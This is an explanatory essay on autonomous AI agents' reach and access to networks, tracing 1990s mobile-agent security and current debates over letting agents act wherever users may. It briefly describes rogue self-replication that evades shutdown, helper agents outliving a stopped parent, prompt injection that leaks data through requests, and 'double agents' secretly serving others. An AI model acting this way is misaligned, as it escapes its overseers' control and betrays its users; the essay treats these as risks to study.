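# Freedom of Movement and Access to Information for Autonomous Network Agents

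## What does it mean for a software agent to move through a network?

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. The idea is decades old, but today "agent" usually means a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) running in a loop with tools such as a web browser. People and companies use these agents to search, log in, buy and write online on their behalf. Users, website owners, developers and governments disagree about where agents should be free to go and what they should be free to read.

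Until recently, this question had little practical importance because agents were too clumsy to finish most web tasks. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, date the change to late 2025 and argue that agents are now limited mainly by permission rather than skill. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for agents, cites network data showing that crawling triggered by users' actions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

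### Agents, principals and sites

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes a program an agent. The model plans its next step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and plans again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the results back. A script that checks an airfare every morning has no such loop, so it breaks if the airline redesigns its page, whereas an agent can look for the new search box.

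The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Both terms come from law and economics, and they can mislead. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that "agent" is a technical term in computer science, while in law an agent has authority to act for a principal and may bind that principal to a contract. Calling a program an agent therefore does not determine whether its user is bound by the purchases it makes.

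A site is any online service an agent visits, whether a website, an app, or a programming interface. A programming interface lets programs exchange data with a service without using pages designed for people.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products, of which 12 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code; 5 are agents that work mainly through a browser or computer screen, such as Perplexity's Comet; and 13 are platforms that businesses use to automate their office work.

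### One task, request by request

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday and book it through the user's airline account. On the web, everything that follows consists of requests and responses. The agent's browser sends a request to the airline's server, and the server sends something back. Requests come mostly in two types: GET, which asks for a page, and POST, which submits something. A simplified version of the booking runs like this:

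| Step | Request to the airline's site | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Open the site | GET, for the search page | A page with an empty search form |
| Search | GET, with the two cities and the date | A list of flights and prices |
| Log in | POST, with the user's email address and password | A session cookie: a short string that the browser attaches to every later request |
| Open the profile | GET, with the cookie | The user's name, passport number and saved cards |
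| Reserve | POST, with the cookie, the flight and the passenger's details | A held seat and a final price |
| Pay | POST, with the cookie and the choice of card | A booking reference, or a demand for a code from the bank |

All six requests come from the machine where the browser runs. If the agent works inside a browser on the user's laptop, they come from the laptop, and the airline sees the user's home internet address. Other agents run on their provider's computers. In March 2026, Google added an entry to its documentation for Google-Agent, the name that agents on Google's infrastructure use when they browse and act for users. Their requests reach the airline from a Google data centre.

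Separately from the exchange with the airline, the harness sends the language model a description of the page after each step and receives the next action in return. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways current browser agents do this. In one, the harness numbers every element of the page, and the model returns a command such as "click [1582]". In the other, the model receives an image of the page and returns the screen coordinates to click. Many agents combine text and image. Since the model usually runs on its developer's servers, the passport number on the profile page may be sent there too, even when the browser runs on the user's laptop.

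The password and the cookie are both credentials, as are keys and tokens that prove a right of access. The plainest definition in the *credential* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, is "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity defines authentication, the check made at login, as proving possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password. An agent with the password passes that check as well as its user does. The airline learns that the visitor holds the right secret, but not whether the visitor is a person or a program.

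### Reach, migration and self-copying

Throughout the booking, the agent's program stayed on one machine and exchanged messages with another, although people say that an agent "visits" a site. Three different things are called movement, and they raise different worries.

Reach is the set of systems to which an agent can send requests from the machine where it runs. Reach depends heavily on that machine. An agent on an office laptop can often contact the payroll server and printers on the company's internal network, while the same agent on a provider's servers usually cannot. Reach does not guarantee access, since an agent can send a request to a bank's website but will get back only a login page if it has no credential.

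Migration is the transfer of a running program, with its code and its state, to another machine where it continues. Its state is its work in progress, such as the fares it has compared so far and the step it has reached. Researchers in the 1990s built mobile agents that travelled this way. Today, most web pages contain small programs that the visitor's browser downloads and runs, which NIST's *mobile code* entry covers. Unlike a migrating agent, such a program normally starts afresh instead of continuing earlier work.

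Self-copying means that a program starts further running copies of itself on other machines. Unlike migration, it leaves at least two programs to stop, and shutting down the original does not stop the copy. Reid and colleagues include an extreme form, "rogue replication", among the failures they analyse. In this case, an agent learns to copy itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, resulting in a persistent population of agents that no organisation agreed to run. A milder case already occurs in ordinary products. Coding agents often start helper agents to work on parts of a job in parallel, and Reid and colleagues warn that the helpers may keep running after someone has stopped the agent that started them.

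Most current agents don't normally migrate or copy themselves as they work. They run on a user's computer or in a provider's data centre and send requests to other systems. For these agents, freedom of movement mainly means which systems they can reach, and a dispute over whether an agent may "enter" a shop's website is about whether the shop should answer its requests.

However, an agent's reach can grow while it works. A link on a page, an address in an email or a new tool from another company can give it access to a destination that nobody considered when setting it up. Reid and colleagues treat this as a risk in its own right, because the agent ends up using more of the network than its approver agreed to.

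### A ladder of access

What an agent can do at the places it reaches varies more than the number of places. It helps to think of a ladder, on which each rung generally takes more trust from somebody:

1. Public pages, such as timetables, news and shop listings, which the site serves to anyone without a credential.
2. Pages behind a login, such as an order history or a newspaper for subscribers.
3. The principal's private files: email, documents, photographs, calendar.
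4. Internal systems of an organisation, such as customer databases, code and payroll.
5. Actions that change something: buying, sending, posting, deleting.

Getting from public pages to pages behind a login is easier than it sounds. Pattison and colleagues describe several ways an agent can do it: controlling a browser in which the user has already logged in, using cookies the user hands over, or working through a plugin in the user's browser. None of these requires the site to issue the agent separate credentials. They also tend to give the agent access to the whole account, since a cookie that gives access to the order history will often give access to the saved addresses too. The problem of delegation is how a principal can grant only part of that access.

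Unlike a shopping account, private files and internal systems contain a lot of other people's information. A mailbox holds messages other people wrote, and a customer database is almost entirely about people who have never heard of the agent. The principal may be entitled to read all of it, but that entitlement may not cover passing it to a model on another company's servers.

The top level, permission to act, does not quite belong on the same scale as the others. Public pages, logins, files and internal systems rank what an agent may read, and at each of those levels it may or may not also be allowed to act. Reading and acting are separate permissions, and granting one should not be taken as granting the other. An agent can post a comment on a public forum without any credential. An accountant's agent might read a company's entire ledger but have no power to pay bills, while an agent that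 submits expense claims has no need to see anyone else's.

The web has had a rough version of this distinction from early on. The 1990s HTTP standard, reproduced on Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* page, says that "the software represents the user" and that a GET request should only retrieve information. Browsers could then warn users that other requests, such as POST, might be unsafe. It would be convenient if allowing only GET requests made an agent read-only.

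In practice this works only roughly. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* page, a reference for web developers, explains that the application on the site's server has to honour the convention, and that the web server cannot enforce it. Some sites cancel a subscription when a visitor opens a link. Others use POST for a harmless search, so an agent that isn't allowed to use POST cannot look up a fare. A GET request can also send information out, because the sender can put any text in its address. A hostile page can exploit this by tricking the agent into treating the page's text as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

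The line between navigating and acting is even harder to see for an agent that works by clicking. The command "Click [1582]" looks the same whether it opens the next page of results or buys the ticket. Telling the two apart before the click requires information about what the button does, which has to come from the site or from a harness that checks.

### Crawlers and user-authorised agents

Programs were visiting websites in bulk long before language models. A crawler is a program that fetches many pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect training data for a model. In its documentation for site owners, Google uses the word for any program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and distinguishes crawlers from fetchers, which typically make a single request for a user. A user-authorised agent visits a site because a particular user asked it to do a task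 there.

OpenAI runs both kinds of visitor under different names. According to OpenAI, GPTBot collects pages that may go into training its models, while ChatGPT-User opens a page when somebody's question calls for it. The difference has consequences for robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. Site owners can turn GPTBot away there, but OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Google is blunter about its own user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore the file because a user requested the visit. Both companies gain from drawing the line where they do. Still, the distinction is not only theirs: Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Google-Agent* page sorts bots by whether their operator drives them directly or end users can control them. (Cloudflare sells protection and delivery services to a large share of websites.)

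The two categories overlap. Pattison and colleagues, who want sites to treat user-authorised agents far better than bots, concede that an agent choosing a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages. To the review site, that half-minute of activity could look much like a crawler's. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that older crawlers indexed pages to send human readers to them, whereas an agent can book a flight without its user opening the airline's site. An airline that earns money by showing hotel offers to human visitors cannot earn it from either kind of program.

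### Who can set a limit

Four parties can each restrict an agent, and they do so by different means.

The user can withhold a password, keep a folder private, or tell the agent to stop before paying. When the agent acts for a company, whoever manages the company's computer systems usually sets these limits.

The developer decides what the software can do and can make it pause for human approval before certain actions. Sandboxes and allowlists are two common tools for limiting an agent. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can affect. NIST's *Sandbox* entry notes that programs in one often have no access to the user's files or the network. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, and anything not on it is refused. A company that runs agents on its own machines can impose both itself.

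The site can require a login, refuse requests that look automated, or forbid agents in its terms of service. Its owner may not have to choose to block agents. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a large network does so by default on newly added domains, turning away visitors it identifies as agents from any page that carries advertisements.

The state can make some of these limits binding and forbid others. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that long predates these agents. Liability under it depends on whether access was "authorized".

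In the Lisbon booking, any one of the four could stop the purchase. For example, the airline's terms may ban automated bookings even if the user has agreed to everything. American courts have only begun to address this conflict. Pattison and colleagues interpret the preliminary injunction in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the company behind Comet, as a step towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform.

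## What did the mobile agents of the 1990s show about programs that travel?

In the 1990s, several companies and university groups built mobile agents, programs that travelled to the machine that held the data or sold the goods instead of sending it requests over the network. David Kotz of Dartmouth College explained in a 1999 interview for Milojicic's *Mobile agent applications* that operating-system researchers had moved running programs between computers before, but usually to balance the load across similar machines. The builders of mobile agents wanted their programs to enter strangers' machines.

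Telescript, from the American company General Magic, made the idea of mobile agents famous. Jim White, one of the leaders of its development, explained their appeal in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996) using the example of clearing old files from a server. An ordinary program first asks for a list of files and then sends one command for each file to be deleted. Every request gets a reply, so deleting n files takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 102 for 50 files. A mobile agent crosses the network once and deletes the files on the server, however many there are.

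The saving mattered when a home computer shared the household's only telephone line and handheld devices relied on slow, expensive wireless links. A user could connect to send the agent, hang up, and reconnect later to collect it. White also had a commercial aim. Outside developers could not persuade a large online service to install their software on its servers, but a service that accepted agents would let any developer offer something new there.

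### Telescript and Aglets

Telescript treated a network as a collection of places, each offering a service such as selling theatre tickets. An agent moved between them with a single instruction, "go", and a ticket that named the destination and conditions such as a deadline. Every participating machine ran a program called the Telescript engine. The engine stopped the agent, packed its code and state, and sent both to the engine at the destination, which resumed the agent at its next instruction. If the trip failed, the agent's own code had to handle the error.

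Each agent carried the identity of the person or organisation it represented and could not hide or falsify it. Machines under one operator formed a region, and a region turned away any agent whose origin the previous region could not prove.

Permits limited what a visiting agent could do. Some limits concerned kinds of action, such as creating other agents, and the engine blocked an agent that tried something its permit did not allow. Others set a maximum lifetime in seconds, size in bytes, or quantity of computation, and the engine destroyed an agent that exceeded one. *Info on Telescript*, a description from the time, explains that without secure permits an agent could clone itself until the machine crashed. Telescript made cloning less attractive by requiring an agent to share its allowance with any agent it created.

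The agent's user, the region and the individual place each issued a permit, and an agent could do only what all three allowed. If the user permitted 100 units of computation, the region 80 and a shop 50, the agent could use 50 units in that shop. When the agent left, the next place's restrictions replaced the shop's.

In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, General Magic's own security specialists, Tardo and Valente (1996), judged the safeguards sufficient for a first generation of applications, subject to certain operating restrictions. Safely running arbitrary programs unfamiliar to the host remained the goal.

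Aglets, developed at IBM in Japan, was probably the most popular of the later systems written in Java. An aglet carried its code and the values of its variables, but not its exact position in the program. A Telescript agent that arrived at a new shop continued with its next instruction, whereas an aglet had to restart and check its saved data, such as a count of shops already visited, to work out what to do.

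Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, compare Telescript with Aglets and find that Telescript, the older system, was more capable in several respects. Its engine controlled the resources an agent consumed, whereas Aglets had no such control at that level. Java made a basic mobile agent system easy to build, and a public list contained 72 systems by 2000, but Carzaniga and colleagues think very few of them advanced the technology.

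### A shopping trip to three hosts

One of White's examples is an agent that looks for the cheapest camera. In a smaller version with invented prices, the agent carries an allowance of 100 units of computation from its user. Like the shopper in White's sample program, it reserves a tenth of this allowance to get home.

| Stop | What happens there | What the agent carries when it leaves |
|---|---|---|
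| Home | The user names a camera | Three shop addresses, 90 units to spend |
| Shop A | The shop quotes $620; the agent uses 20 units | A's price, 70 units |
| Shop B | The shop quotes $600; the agent uses 20 units | Prices from A and B, 50 units |
| Shop C | The shop quotes $570; the agent uses 20 units | All three prices, 30 units |
| Home | The agent recommends shop C | Nothing further |

If shop B's owner is dishonest, the owner can search the agent's memory, find A's price of $620, and quote $619 instead of $600. Or the owner can change A's price to $720 and delete C's address, so that the agent returns home without visiting C and recommends B. In both cases, the user receives a report that looks normal.

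### Who can attack whom

Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, sorted the dangers by attacker and victim. Their report was guidance from NIST, which withdrew it in 2018 because technology had become much more complex. They described four classes:

- An agent can attack its host. It may read data it has no right to see, pose as another agent, or use up the machine's resources, whether through malice or a programming error.
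- A host can attack a visiting agent by spying on it, altering it, delaying it, refusing to run it, or posing as a different host.
- Agents on the same host can attack each other. One might pose as a well-known shop to collect card numbers, flood another with messages, or later deny having made a deal.
- Outsiders can attack the system from elsewhere on the network. Someone who intercepts an agent's order to buy can replay it several times, so that the user buys more than intended.

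Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle surveyed whether mobile agents could make secure transactions and concluded that attacks by hosts appeared the hardest problem to solve. These attacks are hard to prevent because the host's owner controls the processor and memory, and the processor needs the agent's instructions and data in a form it can use. Encryption can protect an agent on its way to the host, but the host normally has to decrypt the agent before running it. Even if the owner leaves the agent's code untouched, the software that executes it can return false results.

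A host can also learn a good deal without reading any secret data. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of an agent that contacts a travel agency. That contact alone suggests that the agent's user will soon be away from home, which would interest a suitcase manufacturer or a burglar.

### The defences and their limits

Sandboxing protects the host but not the agent, since the host runs the sandbox. In one version, the host rewrites the agent's code so that it can only use memory in an assigned area. In another, an interpreter checks the agent's commands and blocks the dangerous ones. Java also could not track how much memory, processor time and network capacity each thread used, so an agent could stay within its sandbox and still use up the machine's resources.

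Resource limits, such as Telescript's permits, were meant to address that problem. They cap the damage from a runaway program, but an agent can do a lot of harm while using few resources, for example by placing one wrong order. They also depend on the host's operator being honest, because the host's engine counts what the agent uses. Shop B's owner could make the engine report that the agent had used up its 90 units, and the agent would then go home without visiting shop C.

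Signed code lets a host check who vouches for a program. The signer runs the code through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, then encrypts the fingerprint with a private key. The host decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key, calculates another from the code it received, and compares the two. If they match, nobody has changed the code since the signer approved it.

A valid signature doesn't show that code is safe, although Jansen and Karygiannis observed that many users of Microsoft's signing system had begun to treat it as proof of safety. A signature made before the agent leaves also can't cover anything the agent learns later. The camera buyer can sign the program and the list of shops in advance, but not shop A's price, which the agent hasn't collected yet. An agent's state has to change as it works, and in 1999 there was no general method for telling legitimate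 changes from malicious ones.

A path history lets a host see where an agent has been. Each host adds an entry naming itself and the next stop, then signs that entry together with the previous one. The next host checks the signatures and can refuse an agent that has passed through a host it doesn't trust. The record may deter tampering by operators who care about their reputation, but it shows only that the agent visited a host, not what the host did to it. Checking also takes longer as the route grows.

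Günter Karjoth and his associates extended the idea from the agent's route to the results it collects. Under their scheme, each shop signs its price, links it to the earlier prices and the next destination, and encrypts it with the user's public key. Shop B's owner then can't read shop A's price or change it unnoticed. However, the agent can't read the prices either, because the key that decrypts them stays on the user's computer. It has to bring all the prices back for that computer to compare, and it can't stop early when it finds a bargain.

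Sander and Tschudin had a more ambitious idea, computing with encrypted functions, which would let a host run a calculation without learning what the calculation was. To have a host compute 3x + 5, for example, the user encrypts the 3 and the 5 with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the agent carries the encrypted numbers to the host. If the host's x is 10, the host multiplies the encrypted 3 by 10, adds the encrypted 5, and gets an encrypted 35. Only the user can decrypt the answer, and the host never sees the 3 or the 5. If researchers could do the same for a digital signature, an agent could sign a contract on a stranger's computer without exposing its user's private key.

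The method needed encryption schemes that worked for arbitrary functions, and Sander and Tschudin had only promising initial results. Even a perfect scheme would not stop a host from refusing to run the agent or from running it repeatedly. *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, an IBM conference paper, also points out that the method works only if the user alone learns the result. An agent that decides to buy has to tell the shop, and the paper argues that protecting such an agent requires at least a little trust in a third party.

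Jansen and Karygiannis recommended that travelling agents carry little worth stealing. A "window shopping" agent could visit the shops and collect prices, while a second agent, which stayed on the user's own machine or another trusted one, kept the private key and completed the purchase. An agent should move less when its task is more sensitive, because losing control of the purchasing agent could cost the user money, while losing the price collector would only be a nuisance.

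### Why the approach faded

In 1995, Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum of IBM published *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?*. Carzaniga and colleagues quote its best-known conclusion, that other methods could do everything mobile agents could. The three researchers were not hostile to the technology. Chess and Harrison also worked with Grosof and others on *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (1995), which proposed meeting points where roaming agents could deal with each other and with servers. But if agents made nothing new possible, they had to be faster, cheaper or more convenient than the alternatives.

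Mobile agents were often no faster than asking each site from home. Suppose the camera agent's code takes up 6 kilobytes and each shop's answer takes up 1 kilobyte. Visiting three shops and returning home takes four journeys, so moving the code uses 24 kilobytes. The agent also carries the answers it has collected, which add 1, then 2, then 3 kilobytes, for a total of 30. Asking each shop from home would take three short questions and 3 kilobytes of answers.

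Mobile agents can reduce network traffic when the data is huge and the answer is small. Dag Johansen, who helped build a mobile agent system called Tacoma, told Milojicic that his group had saved a tremendous amount of traffic by sending agents of 5 or 6 kilobytes to filter satellite images from a store measured in terabytes. The group had expected agents to make many stops, but found that most useful ones made a single trip. For a job like that, it is usually enough to send code that starts fresh on the server, as people already do when they query a database.

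Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, gave ten reasons why mobile agents failed, based largely on personal experience. Four are ordinary engineering complaints: mobile agents perform badly and are hard to design, develop and test. Two others are the lack of software on every host to receive agents and the lack of a shared language for agents and services.

Vigna's other four reasons concern security. Mobile agents are hard to authenticate because it isn't clear whether a host should rely on the identity of the developer, the signer, the user who sent the agent or the last host it visited. A malicious host can "brainwash" an agent and let someone else take the blame. An agent cannot effectively hide a secret that it has to use on a remote host. Finally, mobile agents are suspiciously similar to worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, so a network built to accept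 agents would also help worms spread.

Specialists disagreed about how much security mattered. Carzaniga and colleagues call it arguably the main reason mobile agents failed. Kotz had told Milojicic in 1999 that security was relatively solved for most problems, as long as the application could avoid malicious hosts. Online shopping, one of the main uses proposed for mobile agents, could not easily avoid them. But even with better security, a shop would have had little reason to accept visiting programs on its server when an ordinary website could provide the same information. Carzaniga and colleagues also could not tell whether the lack of a reliable system had caused the lack of applications or resulted from it.

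Meanwhile, simpler technologies took over the uses intended for mobile agents. Search engines removed much of the need for agents that toured sites looking for documents. Web pages delivered small programs to the user's browser, which ran them in a sandbox. The main research conference on mobile agents met for the last time in 2002. That year, in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002) urged the field to study mobile code in all its forms.

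### Migration returns

Some recent designs for networks of AI agents bring back migration. In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) include the ability to migrate in their definition of an agent. They worry that an agent could change hosts every few seconds, while the internet's naming system can take up to about a day to show a new address everywhere. Withdrawing an agent's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, would also be too slow. One remedy they consider is an index that updates in less than a second and stores each agent's cryptographic identity, capabilities and audit log (a record of its actions that others can check).

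*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that may move between the cloud and the edge, meaning computers close to the user or to a machine such as a robot. It calls for networks to recognise which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority and for which task.

These ideas address Vigna's complaint about authentication fairly directly, because they separate the agent's identity from its principal's. Another of the ten objections, that agents need a vocabulary agreed in advance, applies less to language models, which can often work out how to use an unfamiliar service by reading its text. The complaint about missing infrastructure still stands, because both proposals need many organisations to adopt new systems.

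A malicious host is harder to guard against. An identity shows which agent has arrived, and an audit log may help settle a dispute afterwards, but neither stops the host from reading the agent's memory. Raskar and colleagues also propose attaching "runtime attestations", evidence about the software that is running. Such evidence could help if it covered the host as well as the agent and came from something the host's owner could not tamper with. Researchers had already proposed special hardware for that purpose in the mobile agent era.

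If one company runs both the edge computer and the cloud, it may reasonably trust both. Aglets hosts similarly accepted agents only from machines on their trusted lists. An agent that crosses between organisations gets no such protection, and a language-model agent may have more to lose than the camera shopper did. Its model is usually too large to travel with every task. The new host could supply a model, but then the host's owner would control the agent's reasoning. Otherwise the agent has to call its usual model from the new host, and the host's owner can read any password or key it brings to do so.

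## Should an agent be allowed wherever its user is allowed?

Unlike the hosts of mobile agents, a website only has to answer requests, and it already answers the same requests from a person's browser. The case for letting agents in is that if a user may look up a fare or open an account page, the user's software should be able to do it too.

Pattison and colleagues, who are philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, make that case in detail. They propose three principles, which they call delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

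### Three principles

Under the delegation principle, anyone entitled to use a service may ordinarily use it through an authenticated agent, and a site needs a strong reason to block that agent. The argument is that the agent exercises its user's right, not one of its own, just as a relative who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient exercises the patient's authority. A hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient. Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser. A newspaper shouldn't turn readers away because of the browser they use, and an agent is another tool a reader might choose.

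Sites stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, which seems to count against the principle that an agent should be allowed wherever its user is. The reply is that a friend who borrows a newspaper login gets something they might otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent was never going to buy a subscription. That reply doesn't cover the agent's developer, which could keep the articles and train a model on them. Pattison and colleagues treat this as a breach of the delegation, because the law of agency requires an agent to be loyal and to stay within its instructions.

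Sites should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why, so that a user whose agent keeps failing can tell whether to change the agent or leave the site. Agents should also identify themselves and the person who authorised them, because an agent that logs in with a valid password and no identification looks the same as a malicious bot. Where a person could read a page anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it, without giving a name.

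Proportional restriction means that a site may limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. Evidence of the risk can come from past incidents, audits, or safety tests that show how a harm could happen. The restriction must serve its stated aim and be no stricter than that aim requires, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose a theatre finds that agents are holding seats they never pay for. Hiding the programme from agents would fail the test, because reading it doesn't hold any seats. Banning agents from making reservations would solve the problem, but it would also fail the test if a limit of two unpaid reservations per account worked equally well.

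Pattison and colleagues accept restrictions on agents for reasons of server load, fraud, safety or third parties' privacy, or to prevent conduct that would be illegal for the user. They reject restrictions meant to lock in customers' data or protect a site's competitive position, and those based on speculation about what might go wrong.

Boulos (2025), a member of the group, makes the political case separately in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, arguing that large platforms hold power over people's lives comparable to a government's. An airline can use software to charge each traveller as much as possible, and an agent that compares dates and airlines gives the traveller some bargaining power back. Slack's owner, Salesforce, changed its terms to keep out Glean, an AI search tool that customers used on their own data. Boulos thinks competition law can't solve this because it deals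 with monopolies, and the blocking is common across the industry. Boulos therefore wants a specific legal right of access, which would also help Boulos's employer, Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents.

All of this assumes that the agent works for its user. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, supports giving personal agents the ability to deal directly with large platforms, but warns that they could become "double agents" that claim to represent a person while secretly serving someone else. To prevent this, Whitt proposes placing them under legal duties of care and loyalty. Without such duties, the companies that supply the agents could use people's right of access for their own purposes.

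### "No more, no less"

Bandara and colleagues reach a similar position with a shorter argument. Under their "agent-as-human-proxy" principle, an agent acting for a person has the same presumption of access as that person, "no more, no less". If anyone may browse a page anonymously, so may an agent. A subscriber's agent may access what the subscriber has paid for. A person who may not copy a million pages for resale may not send an agent to do it either.

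The principle also applies to payment, so an agent owes a publisher whatever its user would owe. Bandara and colleagues apply this inconsistently. They say a subscription should cover the subscriber's agent at no extra charge, but also that newspapers could sell access for agents separately from subscriptions for people. A subscriber who had to buy both would pay more than the principle allows.

They make two exceptions, for activities that no individual reader engages in: collecting material to train commercial models, and aggregation, where a single system uses a publisher's content to serve millions of people. The second exception may cover a lot of ordinary use. If an AI company's agent fetches a restaurant guide's page separately for each of 10,000 users, each visit is on behalf of a particular person. If the company fetches the page once and reuses it, the guide's server does far less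 work, but no single user's permission covers what the company did.

The two proposals differ most on when a site may refuse an agent. Pattison and colleagues let a site restrict agents if it has evidence of harm and no milder remedy. Bandara and colleagues would reserve blocking for malicious behaviour and have sites limit the rate of everything else.

### From "the user may" to "the user's agent may"

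Whether a user's permission extends to an agent depends on why the site granted it. A bank lets a customer see a balance because the money is the customer's, and that reason also applies when software fetches the number. A university admits a candidate to an online exam to find out what the candidate knows, so an agent can't take the candidate's place. The same is true of a support group, which admits people so that they can talk with other people.

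The comparison with a browser is also limited, because a browser carries out choices that a person makes by clicking, whereas an agent makes many of the choices itself. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, object to treating agents simply as users for this reason. They describe an agent as an intermediary that may misjudge what its principal wants because it lacks information, a familiar problem with human brokers. In their view, sites and users must be able to check what an agent is authorised to do, and users must be able to withdraw that authority.

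Many permissions also rest on an unstated assumption about how people behave. An airline lets anyone search its fares free of charge, and it has rarely needed a limit because people get tired. Suppose the Lisbon traveller now wants the cheapest return trip to Oslo and has flexible dates:

| Who searches | Calculation | Fare searches |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller, for Friday and the days on either side | 3 dates | 3 |
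| An agent, for every date in a month and seven lengths of stay | 30 × 7 | 210 |
| The agent, with a choice of two airports at each end | 210 × 4 | 840 |
| The agent, repeating all of this every six hours for a week | 840 × 28 | 23,520 |

The airline would have answered any one of these searches if the traveller had typed it. But the agent searches faster, makes more searches in total and keeps searching for longer, and these differences cause different problems.

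Speed is the easiest to deal with. If the agent sends 840 searches in a minute, the server has to answer 14 a second, but if it spreads them over six hours, the server answers one every 26 seconds. Slowing the agent doesn't reduce the total. If 10,000 travellers use such agents, the airline answers 8.4 million searches in each round and sells at most 10,000 trips. Persistence mostly affects other travellers. A cheap seat released at three in the morning will go to someone whose agent was watching, even if the traffic adds little to the server's load.

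Estimates of how much agents multiply traffic vary widely. Search Engine Land reports an example from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, in which a shopper visits five sites and an agent visits 5,000. A panellist quoted by IBM said a research agent might make about 20 searches. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may produce 20 times the traffic of a human user. None of these figures is a published measurement, and the platforms have a reason to stress the burden.

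"No more, no less" could mean that an agent may make the same kinds of request as its user, or the same number. Bandara and colleagues in effect limit the number, with a free daily allowance that each publisher sets. For public pages, the proportionality test also supports a numerical limit, because a ban on agents is unnecessary if a cap on searches protects the airline's server. A cap per traveller works only if the airline can tell which requests belong to the same traveller, which is one reason both proposals depend on agents identifying themselves.

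### "It's our server"

Amazon, X and other platforms base their case on ownership. They pay for the machines and the content, and they see no reason to let a rival's product use either. X's head of product threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

Pattison and colleagues reply that owning a site has never given anyone full control over how people use its pages. Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind users, and ad blockers stand between a site and its visitors, and the law has long protected both tools. Platforms also tend to call themselves neutral meeting places when someone tries to hold them liable for what users do there. Pattison and colleagues argue that a platform that claims this neutrality shouldn't dictate which tools people use to reach it.

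The reply is convincing for a platform that people can hardly avoid, but less so for a small shop or a personal blog, which has never claimed to be a neutral meeting place and has little power over anyone. Boulos cites the European Union's Digital Markets Act as a law that recognised this kind of private power, and supports a bipartisan American bill that would apply only to platforms above a certain size. A size threshold would fit the argument from power better than a duty on every site.

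Some sites will admit agents without being required to. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, that no business owner will want to be cut off from a whole new category of customer. That sounds right for a shop that profits from the sale itself. But according to Boulos, Amazon blocks ChatGPT, so sites with goods to sell evidently don't always admit agents.

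### Server load

Agents cost money to serve, and site owners say the cost is rising. Most of the figures come from companies that sell them bot protection or related services, and no company can see the whole web.

Cloudflare announced in June 2026 that bots were making 57.5% of requests for web content. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that Prince called the classification "a bit messy". Thales, which also sells security, gives a similar share, 53%, but thinks bots overtook people in 2023, as Osmonbekov notes. Both figures cover every kind of bot, including the ordinary search crawlers that most sites want.

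AI bots account for much less. In its annual review, Cloudflare (2025) found that they made an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages that year. That figure excludes Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI training and made another 4.5%. The data company 51Degrees put AI bots at 13% of web traffic in September 2026 (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). The two companies observe different sites, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure growth.

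User-authorised agents account for a small share of AI-driven traffic. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), the security firm HUMAN found that agents carrying out tasks in a browser produced about 1.7% of it in 2025. HUMAN also reported that traffic from these agents had grown by 7,851% in a year, a nearly eightyfold increase from almost nothing.

These counts probably miss some agents. As Osmonbekov explains, detection systems catch traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, and agents that imitate human browsing often go undetected. An agent in the user's own browser may well appear in the statistics as a person.

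The burden is already serious for some sites. Tech Times cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, showing that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but about 65% of the traffic that cost most to serve. The foundation blamed programs collecting training data. Pattison and colleagues accept load as a legitimate reason to restrict agents, but they also attribute most of it at present to training crawlers, which their principles don't protect. That answer will get weaker if agent traffic keeps growing as HUMAN describes.

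### Lost advertising

"Bots don't click on ads," Prince told NBC News, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). People who get answers from AI also stop visiting the source pages. Prince said at an event covered in Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026) that this "cuts publishers out of the equation".

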